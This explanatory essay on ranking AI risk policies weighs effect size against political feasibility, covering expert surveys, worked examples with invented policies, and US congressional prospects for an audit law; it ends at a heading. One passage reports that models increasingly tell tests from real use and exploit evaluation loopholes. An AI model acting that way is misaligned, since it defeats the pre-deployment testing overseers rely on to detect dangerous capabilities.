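# Political feasibility in rankings of AI risk policies

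## Ranking policies by effect, and what political feasibility would change

An AI risk policy is a law, standard or agreement that aims to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Examples include mandatory safety audits, legal protection for researchers who find and disclose flaws in AI systems, and voluntary safety standards among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Governments and campaign groups cannot pursue every proposal at once, so analysts rank them, commonly by how much risk each would remove. But a policy removes risk only if somebody adopts it, and legislators, companies or voters may resist one that would remove a great deal. Analysts disagree about whether a ranking should take account of that resistance.

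One reason to set priorities is the number of possible harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which is a survey of experts in several rounds, usually anonymous and with feedback between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, where "catastrophic" meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. These ratings are expert judgments, and they treat mitigation as a package, so they don't show which measures would account for the drop from 18 to five or which laws would best address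 the worst risks.

Diakopoulos (2026) and co-authors address that further problem with a method for comparing policies against a specified AI harm. They combine participants' evaluations of the policies, expert estimates of implementation costs, and a language model's assessment of how much people would think each policy reduces the harm. Public approval and cost both affect whether a policy passes, but neither is an estimate of how likely it is to pass.

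### Three users of a ranking

A legislator with one bill to sponsor or a vote to cast wants to know which of the bills within her reach would do the most good as law, and how much her support would help. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) uses a bill to improve American health care to illustrate how a person's position affects what they can do for a bill. A senator can make the bill more likely to pass just by voting for it, while campaigners outside the Senate have to change the minds of voters and politicians, which takes far more time and money.

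Funders and campaigns want to use their money and staff where they would make the most difference. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, written to choose among charities that work on existential risk, describes policy work as raising the probability that policies and regulations will reduce that risk. On this view, a donor cares less about how likely a bill is to pass than about how much a donation would raise that likelihood. Donating is a poor use of money if the bill is sure to pass anyway or if no campaign could get it passed.

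A public body that describes policy options doesn't vote or campaign for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment* require an assessment for Commission initiatives likely to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts, and describe the assessment as an aid to decision-making, not a substitute for it. Officials under that rule want to know what each option would do and what stands in its way, so that somebody else can choose. But officials also narrow the options before a minister sees them. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the evidence behind British regulation, describes a procedure from the Treasury's appraisal manual in which officials draw up a long list of options and cut it to a smaller number for full appraisal. The manual encourages them to consult interested parties while the list is still long. If officials drop an option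 while shortening the list because it looks politically hopeless, nobody fully estimates what it would have achieved.

### Effect, politics and practicality

Effect size is how much a policy would reduce a stated harm if a government adopted it and carried it out, compared with not having it. The harm has to be stated because the same policy can have different effects on different harms. For example, an audit law might prevent many leaks of private data but very few attacks with biological weapons. An effect-only ranking orders policies by effect size, regardless of how likely governments are to adopt them.

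Political feasibility is the probability that the responsible body adopts a policy in a stated place and period, given a stated amount of effort on the policy's behalf. Most elements of this definition appear in Dror (1969). *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, written for the RAND Corporation, defined the term in three connected ways: as an actor's ability to influence and implement policies, as a probability distribution for each policy alternative, and as a range of alternatives that varies with time. The claim "mandatory audits are infeasible" is therefore incomplete, because it could concern the US Congress or a single state, next year or the next decade, and a bill with no organized support or one with a large campaign behind it.

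Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 US-based experts in January and February 2025 about 11 categories of policy measures. The experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and the researchers concluded that progress might depend on the states, industry and nongovernmental groups. The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors least promising, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most promising. Because they were judging feasibility as well as desirability, the low rating of mandatory audits does not show that they expected audits to do little. The ratings also reflect American politics as the panel saw it in early 2025, so they may not hold in other countries or later years.

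A probability alone is also hard to check or act on. In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) complained that people use "political feasibility" far more loosely than "technical feasibility" or "economic feasibility", where they can identify the constraint they mean. He wanted analysts to be able to identify political constraints too, and he grouped these into three kinds: limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its costs and benefits, and the institutional framework. An analyst who follows this advice might report that a bill lacks a majority in a certain committee, or that it puts all its costs on one industry. Much of the work is identifying the coalition, meaning the actors whose support, or lack of opposition, a policy needs to be adopted.

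Majone also warned against confusing political feasibility with political cost. A senator may be able to pass a bill that later loses her the seat. Silva agrees that such a risk doesn't change what is feasible for her. But it helps predict how her colleagues will vote, so an analyst estimating the chance of adoption cannot ignore it.

Technical feasibility is whether people can carry out a measure with existing tools and staff, whatever its political support. A legislature could vote unanimously for yearly inspections of every frontier model even if nobody in the country were qualified to do them. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, counts technology among the resources that limit what a society can do, and notes that this limit changes with knowledge: eradicating a disease may be impossible until somebody discovers a vaccine, and the wish to eradicate it can be a reason to pay for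 the research. Similarly, a lack of qualified inspectors may be a reason to train them, while a lack of political support is a reason to look for allies.

Climate analysts draw the same distinctions. Vanderbilt Law School's *Incorporating Feasibility into Climate Mitigation Analysis* separates three questions: whether governments can adopt a policy, whether they can implement it, and whether it will induce the desired behavior in the people and firms it targets. The third question is part of estimating effect size. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, likewise treats the difficulty of implementing a policy separately from its political support. In *What is Political About Political Feasibility?*, Erman observes that some writers apply "political feasibility" to every practical constraint and others to one constraint among several. Erman thinks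 both uses obscure what is distinctively political about it. The broad usage also makes a ranking less informative, because a reader told only that a policy is "infeasible" cannot tell whether it lacks political support or would be too hard to implement.

### A limit or a matter of degree

"Infeasible" can also mean either that nobody could do the thing or that an attempt would probably fail. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives a test for each meaning. Its yes-or-no test rules out an action that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or of nature. Under its comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries to bring it about is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints. Soft constraints, which include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, make success less likely but not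 impossible.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues that a yes-or-no test of feasibility is nearly useless in politics. In her example, a vineyard's grapes will rot unless somebody picks them soon. A fruit-pickers' union with nothing else to do will very probably manage it, and a single picker almost certainly will not. But anyone unwilling to put the single picker's chance at exactly zero has to call the outcome feasible in both cases. Similarly, mandatory audits, licenses for large training runs and voluntary standards break no law of nature, so they all pass the test and it cannot rank them. Lawford-Smith proposes treating feasibility as a matter of degree and weighing it alongside how desirable an outcome is and how risky the attempt would be.

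Degrees of feasibility also change over time. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese now, but she can take a class, so it is in her power to speak it later. A coalition that does not exist this year may exist in five years if somebody starts building it now. This is one reason to state the period and the amount of effort that any estimate of political feasibility assumes.

The condition "given that the agent tries" creates a problem for anyone who ranks policies for legislators. In Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account, as Silva explains it, other people's unwillingness is a soft constraint on what an agent can achieve, but the agent's own unwillingness is not. Suppose an analyst ranks a bill lower because most members of a parliament dislike it, then gives the ranking to those members. Each member can fairly treat the others' dislike as an obstacle, but not her own, since that is what she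 is deciding about. A funder outside the parliament can take every member's attitude as given.

### Two invented policies

In this example with invented numbers, a country's legislature is considering two proposals, and advocates will keep spending the same amount on each as they do now. Policy A would prevent 10 of every 100 serious AI incidents that would otherwise occur, and has a 20% chance of adoption within three years. Policy B would prevent 2 of every 100 and has an 80% chance. The government has the staff and tools to carry out either one.

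A's effect is five times as large as B's, but B is four times as politically feasible. The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them, which gives an expected value of 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 prevented incidents for A and 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 for B. A still leads, but only by a quarter. Some other ways of combining the numbers would put B first.

Policy A's expected value of 2.0 is an average of two possible outcomes: a 20% chance of preventing 10 incidents in every 100 and an 80% chance of preventing none. Its lead over B is also sensitive to the estimate of its chance of adoption. The break-even probability, the chance of adoption at which two policies have the same expected value, is 16% for A, because 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, the expected value of B. An analyst who put A's chance at 15% instead of 20% would rank B first, and five percentage points is a small difference in a forecast about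 a legislature. A feasibility adjustment is any change an analyst makes to a policy's rank because of its chance of adoption.

The three users can correctly read these figures in different ways. A legislator with the deciding vote on both bills can ignore the 20% and 80% chances, because she decides the outcome, and should prefer A for its larger effect. A funder needs to know how much a grant would raise each policy's chance of passing. If it would raise either chance by five points, it would prevent 0.5 incidents in expectation when spent on A and 0.1 when spent on B. But if A's entrenched opponents mean the grant would change nothing there, while B's chance would rise from 80% to 90%, the grant would prevent none when spent on A and 0.2 when spent on B. The funder should then back B, even though it has the lower expected value. Officials who describe the options can report the effect and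 the chance side by side and leave the multiplication to the minister.

The example also considers the policies one at a time. Hamlin notes that actions which are each feasible alone may not be feasible together, as when a legislature has time for only one technology bill. Silva would assess each policy separately first and consider combinations only when someone has to decide what to do. That order is reasonable as long as the analyst does go on to consider combinations.

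### The dispute

Those who favor adjusting rankings for feasibility point out that a policy nobody adopts prevents nothing, and that one adopted ten years late allows ten years of harm. They argue that ranking by effect alone can draw scarce effort toward an ideal law and away from weaker laws that could have passed. *Accounting for political feasibility in climate instrument choice* (2014) makes this case about climate policy, where analysts compared instruments by their expected performance after adoption, came to prefer a comprehensive carbon price, and left out how long adoption might take. Those who would keep politics out of the ranking reply that the chance of adoption depends on what people want, including people who stand to lose by the policy. If analysts include that chance in the score, a policy's opponents can lower its rank merely by opposing it, and readers no longer see the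 effect estimate that might have changed their minds. Spiekermann, in *Political Feasibility is Political*, accepts that considering feasibility is useful, but objects when theorists present it as a conceptual limit on what anyone could be obliged to do. A legislator who receives an adjusted ranking may also not know that it is adjusted, and may mark the same policy down again for being unlikely to pass, an error known as double discounting.

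## Estimating what a policy would do if it were adopted

Both sides of this dispute need an estimate of each policy's effect, whether or not they then adjust it. Suppose Policy A in the example above, which would prevent 10 of every 100 serious AI incidents, is a law requiring frontier developers to let outside auditors test each model before release. To arrive at the figure of 10, an analyst has to specify the harm and the period, set a baseline, state how far developers would comply, estimate the effect, and give a range around that estimate.

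### From a named harm to a range

"Serious AI incident" is too vague to estimate until the analyst specifies how much damage counts as serious and over what period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale for ten kinds of harm over five years. A "substantial" harm, the middle level, kills between 1 and 99 people or costs between $1 million and $100 million. The top level is "catastrophic". The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. For example, lasting authoritarian rule is on the same level as a million deaths, though it might be closer in severity to 100 million. How the scale weighs authoritarian rule could move a policy that protects elections several places up or down the ranking.

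The baseline is what would happen over the same period without the policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. An audit law adds little if most developers would hire outside auditors anyway, and a good deal more if competition would push them to drop the practice. Because the baseline is a forecast, two analysts who agree about what an audit does can still disagree about the effect of the law.

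The analyst then states how many developers would comply and what the regulator would do about the rest. An analyst who expects lawmakers to weaken the bill may assume weak enforcement without saying so, which would mix a political forecast into the estimate of the policy's effects.

With those assumptions fixed, the analyst can model the effect from data, ask experts for it, or have a language model supply a score, as Diakopoulos and co-authors do. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, offer a routine for cases where good data are missing. They wrote it for researchers who must guess a treatment's average effect before they run a trial. The researcher starts with the effect when the treatment works as intended (X), considers the range of effects in real conditions, and then estimates the share of cases in which the treatment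 does nothing at all (p). If the range runs from zero to X, its midpoint is half of X, and the average effect is roughly

(1 − p) × 0.5 × X.

For direct interventions in medicine and social science, Gelman and colleagues suggest setting p at 50% by default, which makes the average effect a quarter of the intended one. If a properly conducted audit would prevent 40 of every 100 serious incidents, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10, the figure for Policy A. For marketing, which people mostly ignore, they set p at 90%, which would lower the estimate for the same audit law to 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2. Neither default comes from AI regulation, so an analyst would have to argue for a value of p. The analyst should also measure p as a share of incidents, not companies, because if one developer accounts for most of the danger and ignores its auditors, nine others heeding theirs does little to raise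 the average effect.

Finally, the analyst gives a range. People tend to make these ranges too narrow. Gelman and colleagues cite research in which experts' 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Asking experts to think through the full range of possibilities first can help. Gelman and colleagues tried versions of their exercise on three researchers who were planning studies. One researcher found that his separate guesses implied an average effect he considered implausible, and thought he might have put too many people in the group that responds most.

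### Why most estimates are expert judgment

For a common harm such as card fraud, an analyst can compare the rate before and after a law, or between places with and without it. AI catastrophes have no past rate to compare, and waiting to see whether one happens wouldn't help much. Suppose a law cuts the chance of a catastrophe within five years from 12% to 6%. The chance of no catastrophe would then be 94% with the law and 88% without it, so five years without one would be very weak evidence that the law worked.

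Bengio and colleagues find that even for well-documented harms, such as scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI, systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Researchers can measure some intermediate results, such as how often a filter blocks dangerous requests in a test. But the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which covers technical safeguards, concludes that their overall effectiveness is uncertain. Sophisticated attackers can get around them, developers apply them inconsistently, and the field has few shared metrics for how well they perform in real use. Even with a reliable block rate, someone would have to judge how many would-be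 attackers would give up and how many would switch to another model. Most of the estimate therefore depends on expert judgment, and Gelman and colleagues warn that experts may rely on a biased literature and on their own hopes for what they study.

### What the 272 experts estimated

The Delphi study is the largest recent attempt to quantify AI risks with and without mitigation. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, once for a business-as-usual scenario and once for a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. After the first round, they saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

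With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe within five years fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states. No risk fell below 5%. The number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, which makes the changes look larger than they were, because the 10% line is only a reference point the researchers chose for comparison. For example, with mitigations, the estimate was 9% for AI systems pursuing their own goals and 11% for inequality and unemployment, so the two risks fall on opposite sides of the line despite being only two points apart.

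How informative these figures are about policy depends on what the experts took "pragmatic" to mean. The researchers told them only that organizations and governments would "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". They kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different packages of policies. In pilot tests with six experts, participants took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, as the researchers had intended.

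Feasibility is therefore partly built into the question. The scenario assumes that governments and companies act, so the answers contain no explicit discount for the chance of adoption. But experts imagine only the actions they consider realistic. An expert who thinks that licenses for large training runs would work well, but that no legislature will ever require them, would probably leave them out. An analyst who treated the fall from 21.5% to 12% as a measure of effectiveness alone, and then reduced it to account for political resistance, would partly count that resistance twice. The analyst also can't remove the influence of political feasibility afterwards, because the question's wording doesn't separate politics from cost or technical difficulty. The 12% is an estimate of the risk remaining after realistic efforts, and a more ambitious program might lower that risk further.

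The business-as-usual scenario assumed that organizations and governments would keep their existing practices and add no new measures specific to AI. Some would probably add measures anyway, so the gap between the scenarios may be larger than the difference any new policy would make.

MIT's *Severity Rankings*, a web page that presents the study's data, orders the risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity. This order may not show where policy does the most good. The reductions all fell between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and the study's design can't distinguish between the researchers' three explanations for the larger ones: measures may work better against those risks, work on them may already be under way, or risks that start higher may have further to fall. The researchers propose a separate Delphi study on which mitigations would work.

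They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. If the experts' estimates were twice the true probability in both scenarios, the real fall for dangerous capabilities would be under five percentage points instead of 9.5, but the proportional fall would still be about 44%. An analyst who distrusts the absolute figures can therefore more safely use the proportional reduction, though it is still the estimated effect of an unnamed package.

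### The 2024 survey of 27 measures

An earlier survey did name its measures. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts in August 2024 to assess 27 measures that developers could take, and 76 completed the questionnaire. It covered four risks: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful bias. The experts rated their agreement that each measure "would effectively reduce" each risk, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

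Uuk and colleagues told experts to assume that the law required the measure, that developers carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions remove most of the politics from the question. Experts could mark a measure "not feasible" only on technical grounds, if the science or engineering behind it was too immature, and no more than 9% did so for any measure. The instruction may also help explain why audits did well in this survey and badly in the one by Romanosky and colleagues, which did not set feasibility aside.

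Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the widest support, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. For risk assessments before deployment, 70% to 86% agreed, and for third-party audits before deployment, 62% to 87% did. Almost two-thirds of the experts included audits when asked to choose the best combination of ten measures.

These percentages show how many people agree, not how much risk they expect a measure to remove. Suppose 90% of experts agree that one measure works and expect it to cut a risk by 1%, while 60% agree that a second measure works and expect it to cut the risk by 30%. If the remaining experts in each case expect no effect, the average expected reduction is 0.9% for the first measure and 18% for the second. An analyst who used the agreement shares as effect sizes would rank the two in the wrong order.

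In a preliminary survey, the same team asked a question closer to the size of each policy's effect: how effective 37 measures were likely to be over the next five years. The 15 respondents, all attending a workshop, gave the highest rating to red-line thresholds, which would force a developer to halt if a model became too dangerous. Incident reporting ranked first in the main survey. The different question may not explain this change, because the sample was very small and the two groups of respondents differed. But no measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority of the 15, so an agreement share of 91% may not mean that respondents expect a large effect.

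Uuk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their survey. People in industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who answered, and several participants objected that a measure's effect would depend heavily on whether it was properly implemented and verified. The researchers called for evidence on how incident rates, costs and safety outcomes change when developers adopt these measures.

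Later work has supplied little of that evidence, and some of that work weakens the case for assuming ideal execution. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This matters for audits and risk assessments, two of the favorites in the 2024 survey, because both depend on tests that reveal what a model can do. In a foreword to the same volume, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. An analyst writing in 2026 can still use the 2024 survey to decide which measures deserve a proper estimate, but would have to reassess how well an audit could work.

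### How wide ranges produce ties

These judgments have wide ranges, so a ranking that looks clear from the central estimates may not hold. The table adds two more invented policies, C and D, to A and B. A calculation further down explains the last column.

| Policy | Incidents prevented per 100 | 95% range | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 to 19 | 6.5 |
| C | 8 | 4 to 12 | 7.1 |
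| D | 6 | 0 to 12 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2.1 |

To see whether A beats C, the analyst needs a range for the difference between them. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, their half-widths of 9 and 4 combine to give the difference a half-width of √(9² + 4²), or about 9.8. The difference is therefore 2, give or take 9.8, so C could easily be better than A. Of the six possible pairs, only C and B have a range that excludes zero, with C ahead. Even A and B, first and last in the table, are statistically tied, because the range for their difference runs from about −1 to 17.

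Two policies can tie in this sense without being equally good. On these numbers, A has about a two in three chance of being better than C, so someone who had to choose today with no other information would have some reason to choose A. The errors in the estimates may also be correlated. If one optimistic panel supplied all four estimates, its optimism would raise them together, and the differences between them would be more certain than the separate ranges suggest.

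The Delphi results have ranges of this kind. The 95% interval for the chance of catastrophe under business as usual runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. The intervals overlap, although their central estimates are almost nine points apart. They cover only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts, not the possibility that experts in general are wrong.

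Economists have methods for choosing among policies under this sort of uncertainty. Moon (2025), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, considers a planner who must decide how much to spend on each of many policies when some estimates are much noisier than others. Very high estimates are often partly luck, especially when they are noisy. Moon therefore recommends shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward what is typical for policies of its type, and pulls noisier estimates further.

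Suppose the analyst expects policies like these to prevent about 5 incidents per 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of each estimate is about a quarter of the width of its 95% range, so it is 4.5 for A and 2 for C. The weight on an estimate is 3² ÷ (3² + its standard error squared), or 0.31 for A and 0.69 for C. A's estimate becomes 5 + 0.31 × (10 − 5) = 6.5, and C's becomes 5 + 0.69 × (8 − 5) = 7.1. C now ranks first, even though the evidence about both policies is unchanged and the planner is not averse to risk.

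Moon estimates the typical effect and its spread from the whole collection of policies. Moon also points to other approaches, including work by Mogstad and co-authors on the uncertainty of the ranks themselves. Much of the ranking literature penalizes a wrong order, whereas Moon counts the welfare lost by acting on it. Moon's measure is usually better for a funder or legislator, since swapping two policies with nearly the same effect loses very little welfare.

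Moon's method assumes that each estimate comes from an empirical study, is centered on the true value and has a known margin of error. Expert ratings of AI policies don't clearly meet any of those conditions. Shrinkage can correct for some estimates being noisier than others, but if every expert overrates audits for the same reason, pooling their answers won't remove the error.

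## Estimating what a coalition will accept

The figures for Policy A, the audit law, included a 20% chance of adoption within three years. An analyst could try to estimate this chance by listing the actors who can block the policy, counting how often similar bills pass, polling voters, convening a panel of experts or collecting dated forecasts. These methods measure different things, and some don't produce a probability. The differences are easier to see in a real case, such as the prospects in December 2026 for a US federal law requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

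### Who could block the law

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), their majorities will be 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so an audit law would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would be 11 short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

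The analyst then has to find out what each of these actors wants. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates and that Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but differ over licensing, liability and taxation. Developers have no vote, but they lobby, and some favor outside review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would have evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce regularly review each large developer, and it would override some state laws on the same subjects.

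Whether a federal audit law overrides state AI laws could decide who joins the coalition. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. But Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. An audit law with an override might therefore win over developers and lose Democrats, while one without it might do the reverse. An analyst who estimates the chance of "a federal audit law" needs to say whether that law includes an override.

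To turn a list of blockers into a probability, the analyst has to estimate the chance of getting past each one. Suppose an analyst gives the law a 90% chance in the House, a 40% chance of reaching 60 votes in the Senate if it passes the House, and a 50% chance of surviving the president if it passes the Senate. The chance of adoption is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%. Other analysts might differ by ten points or less on each estimate and get quite different results. A more pessimistic one might use 85%, 30% and 40%, which gives 10%, while a more optimistic one might use 95%, 50% and 60%, which gives about 29%. Policy A had a break-even probability of 16%, so a disagreement of this size would change whether it ranked above or below Policy B.

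The list shows where effort would make a difference better than any of the other methods does. It is less informative about how strongly each actor feels and what each would trade. It also depends on the route a bill takes. Sponsors can attach an audit requirement to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defense authorization, and a president who would veto the requirement alone might not veto the whole package.

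### Counting similar bills

A base rate is the share of similar past attempts that succeeded. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and that almost 150 became law, a rate of about 12%. Congress has been much slower. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required outside audits of advanced AI developers.

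The 12% figure is a useful check on optimism, but it averages over very different bills. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the state bills cover topics as varied as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI, and that the media calls them all "AI legislation". A ban on sexual deepfakes has few organized opponents, while an audit law imposes costs on some of the richest companies in the world. An analyst who looks only at audit bills for frontier developers will have too few cases to calculate a rate.

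The rate also describes single bills, but a funder may care whether any state acts. A policy that is unlikely to pass in any given state can still be likely to pass in at least one. If legislators in ten states introduce the same proposal and each bill has a 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, assuming the outcomes are independent. In practice, states copy one another and face the same national lobbies, so the true figure could be well below 72%.

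Even deciding whether a bill has failed can be difficult. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 became the first state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, but an analyst who counted bills at the end of 2025 would have listed it as failed. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315*, a senator filed it in January 2025, and in April it went back to the committee that assigns bills. Nothing more happened until May 2026, when the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill on the same day.

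### Polls, and what people believe others want

Polls measure what voters say they want. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, so the result doesn't show how much voters cared about each. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills and local construction, and may have no opinion on AI policies such as audits.

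Even if a poll on audits alone showed public support, legislators might not adopt them. Most voters never vote on a bill, and a legislator may care more about a small group that will punish her for her vote than about a large majority that won't notice it. She also acts on what she believes her voters want, and she can be wrong.

Research on climate change suggests that such errors can be large. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but the average guess was 37% to 43%. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight climate change,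 but respondents guessed on average that 43% of their fellow citizens would.

Politicians make similar mistakes. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron 2018) draws on surveys in which 3,765 American politicians estimated opinion in their own districts on nine issues. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, Republicans more than Democrats.

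Some of the climate gap may come from respondents who overstate their own support, since they can tell a pollster they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it. None of these studies concerns AI. A researcher could test for the same error in AI policy by asking legislators to guess what share of their voters favor mandatory audits and comparing the guesses with a poll of those voters.

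If legislators do underestimate support, their mistaken belief is itself an obstacle, so a low estimate of feasibility may be correct while they hold it. But publishing a good poll could remove that obstacle with little effort, which is another reason to state how much effort an estimate assumes. Experts on a panel may share the legislators' mistake, in which case their pessimism would not be independent evidence.

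### The RAND panel

The study by Romanosky and colleagues, published by RAND in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to have experts judge the feasibility of American AI policies. Over three rounds in early 2025, 24 experts considered whether each category of measures could give people reasons to act in ways that reduce the risk of catastrophe. They weren't strongly optimistic about any approach. They rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they were more skeptical that most were feasible.

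Romanosky and colleagues describe the three least promising categories, which include mandatory audits, as stricter and heavier-handed than the alternatives. That may partly explain their low ranking, since companies have more reason to fight a strict rule and only a government can impose one. The two favorites, voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks, don't need an act of Congress. The researchers advise decision-makers to concentrate on promising measures that can go ahead without the federal government, and suggest near-term improvements such as well-structured disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

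The ranking is hard to use as a measure of feasibility because it mixes feasibility with desirability. A feasibility adjustment based on it could lower the score of audits partly because some experts disliked them. The panel was also small, with 24 members. Even if they were a random sample of American experts, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The skepticism may have grown because participants learned from one another's good arguments, or because they drifted toward the majority view. Trump also took office for his second term while the study was running, which may have contributed.

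### The European panel

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a European study, asked about desirability and probability separately. In April 2024, the researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both, so the panel had 29 members. The study was a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus, so the researchers let new people join halfway and did not ask anyone to revise earlier answers.

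In the first round, participants rated statements about the future on two five-point scales, from very unlikely to very likely and from very undesirable to very desirable. The table shows the share of participants who chose one of the top two points on each scale.

| Statement | Desirable | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 86% | 28% |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 48% | 9% |
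| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 0% | 81% |
| The EU's approach hinders innovation and drives companies and investors elsewhere | 5% | 19% |

Experts saw the most desirable policies, including global governance and more citizen participation, as some of the least feasible, which Ojanen and colleagues call a desirability-probability gap. The first two rows show this gap clearly. But severe restrictions on larger models scored lower than global governance on both scales, so an analyst can't assume that more desirable policies are less likely to pass. The sample was also small, so the 9% who thought severe restrictions likely were only two of 22 respondents.

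The answers are also not probabilities. "Likely" could mean 55% to one respondent and 90% to another, and the midpoint of the scale could mean an even chance or no opinion. An analyst would have to guess what respondents meant before multiplying their ratings by an effect size.

Another result suggests that feasibility can affect a ranking without anyone intending it. Several experts stressed citizen participation in their written comments, but participation came last when they had to rank priorities for AI governance in the survey. Ojanen and colleagues think doubts about feasibility may explain the difference. If so, some experts adjusted for feasibility when asked about importance, and nobody can tell by how much.

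The European panel was also much less favorable to voluntary measures than the American one. In its second round, 80% disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One respondent cited Britain, where developers had promised early access to their models for testing and, by this account, did not provide it. The two panels' results are compatible because the Europeans said what the EU should do, while the Americans were partly judging what could happen in the United States. The European panel's makeup may also have affected its result, since only one person from industry answered the second round. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about what companies would accept.

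### Forecasts with a date

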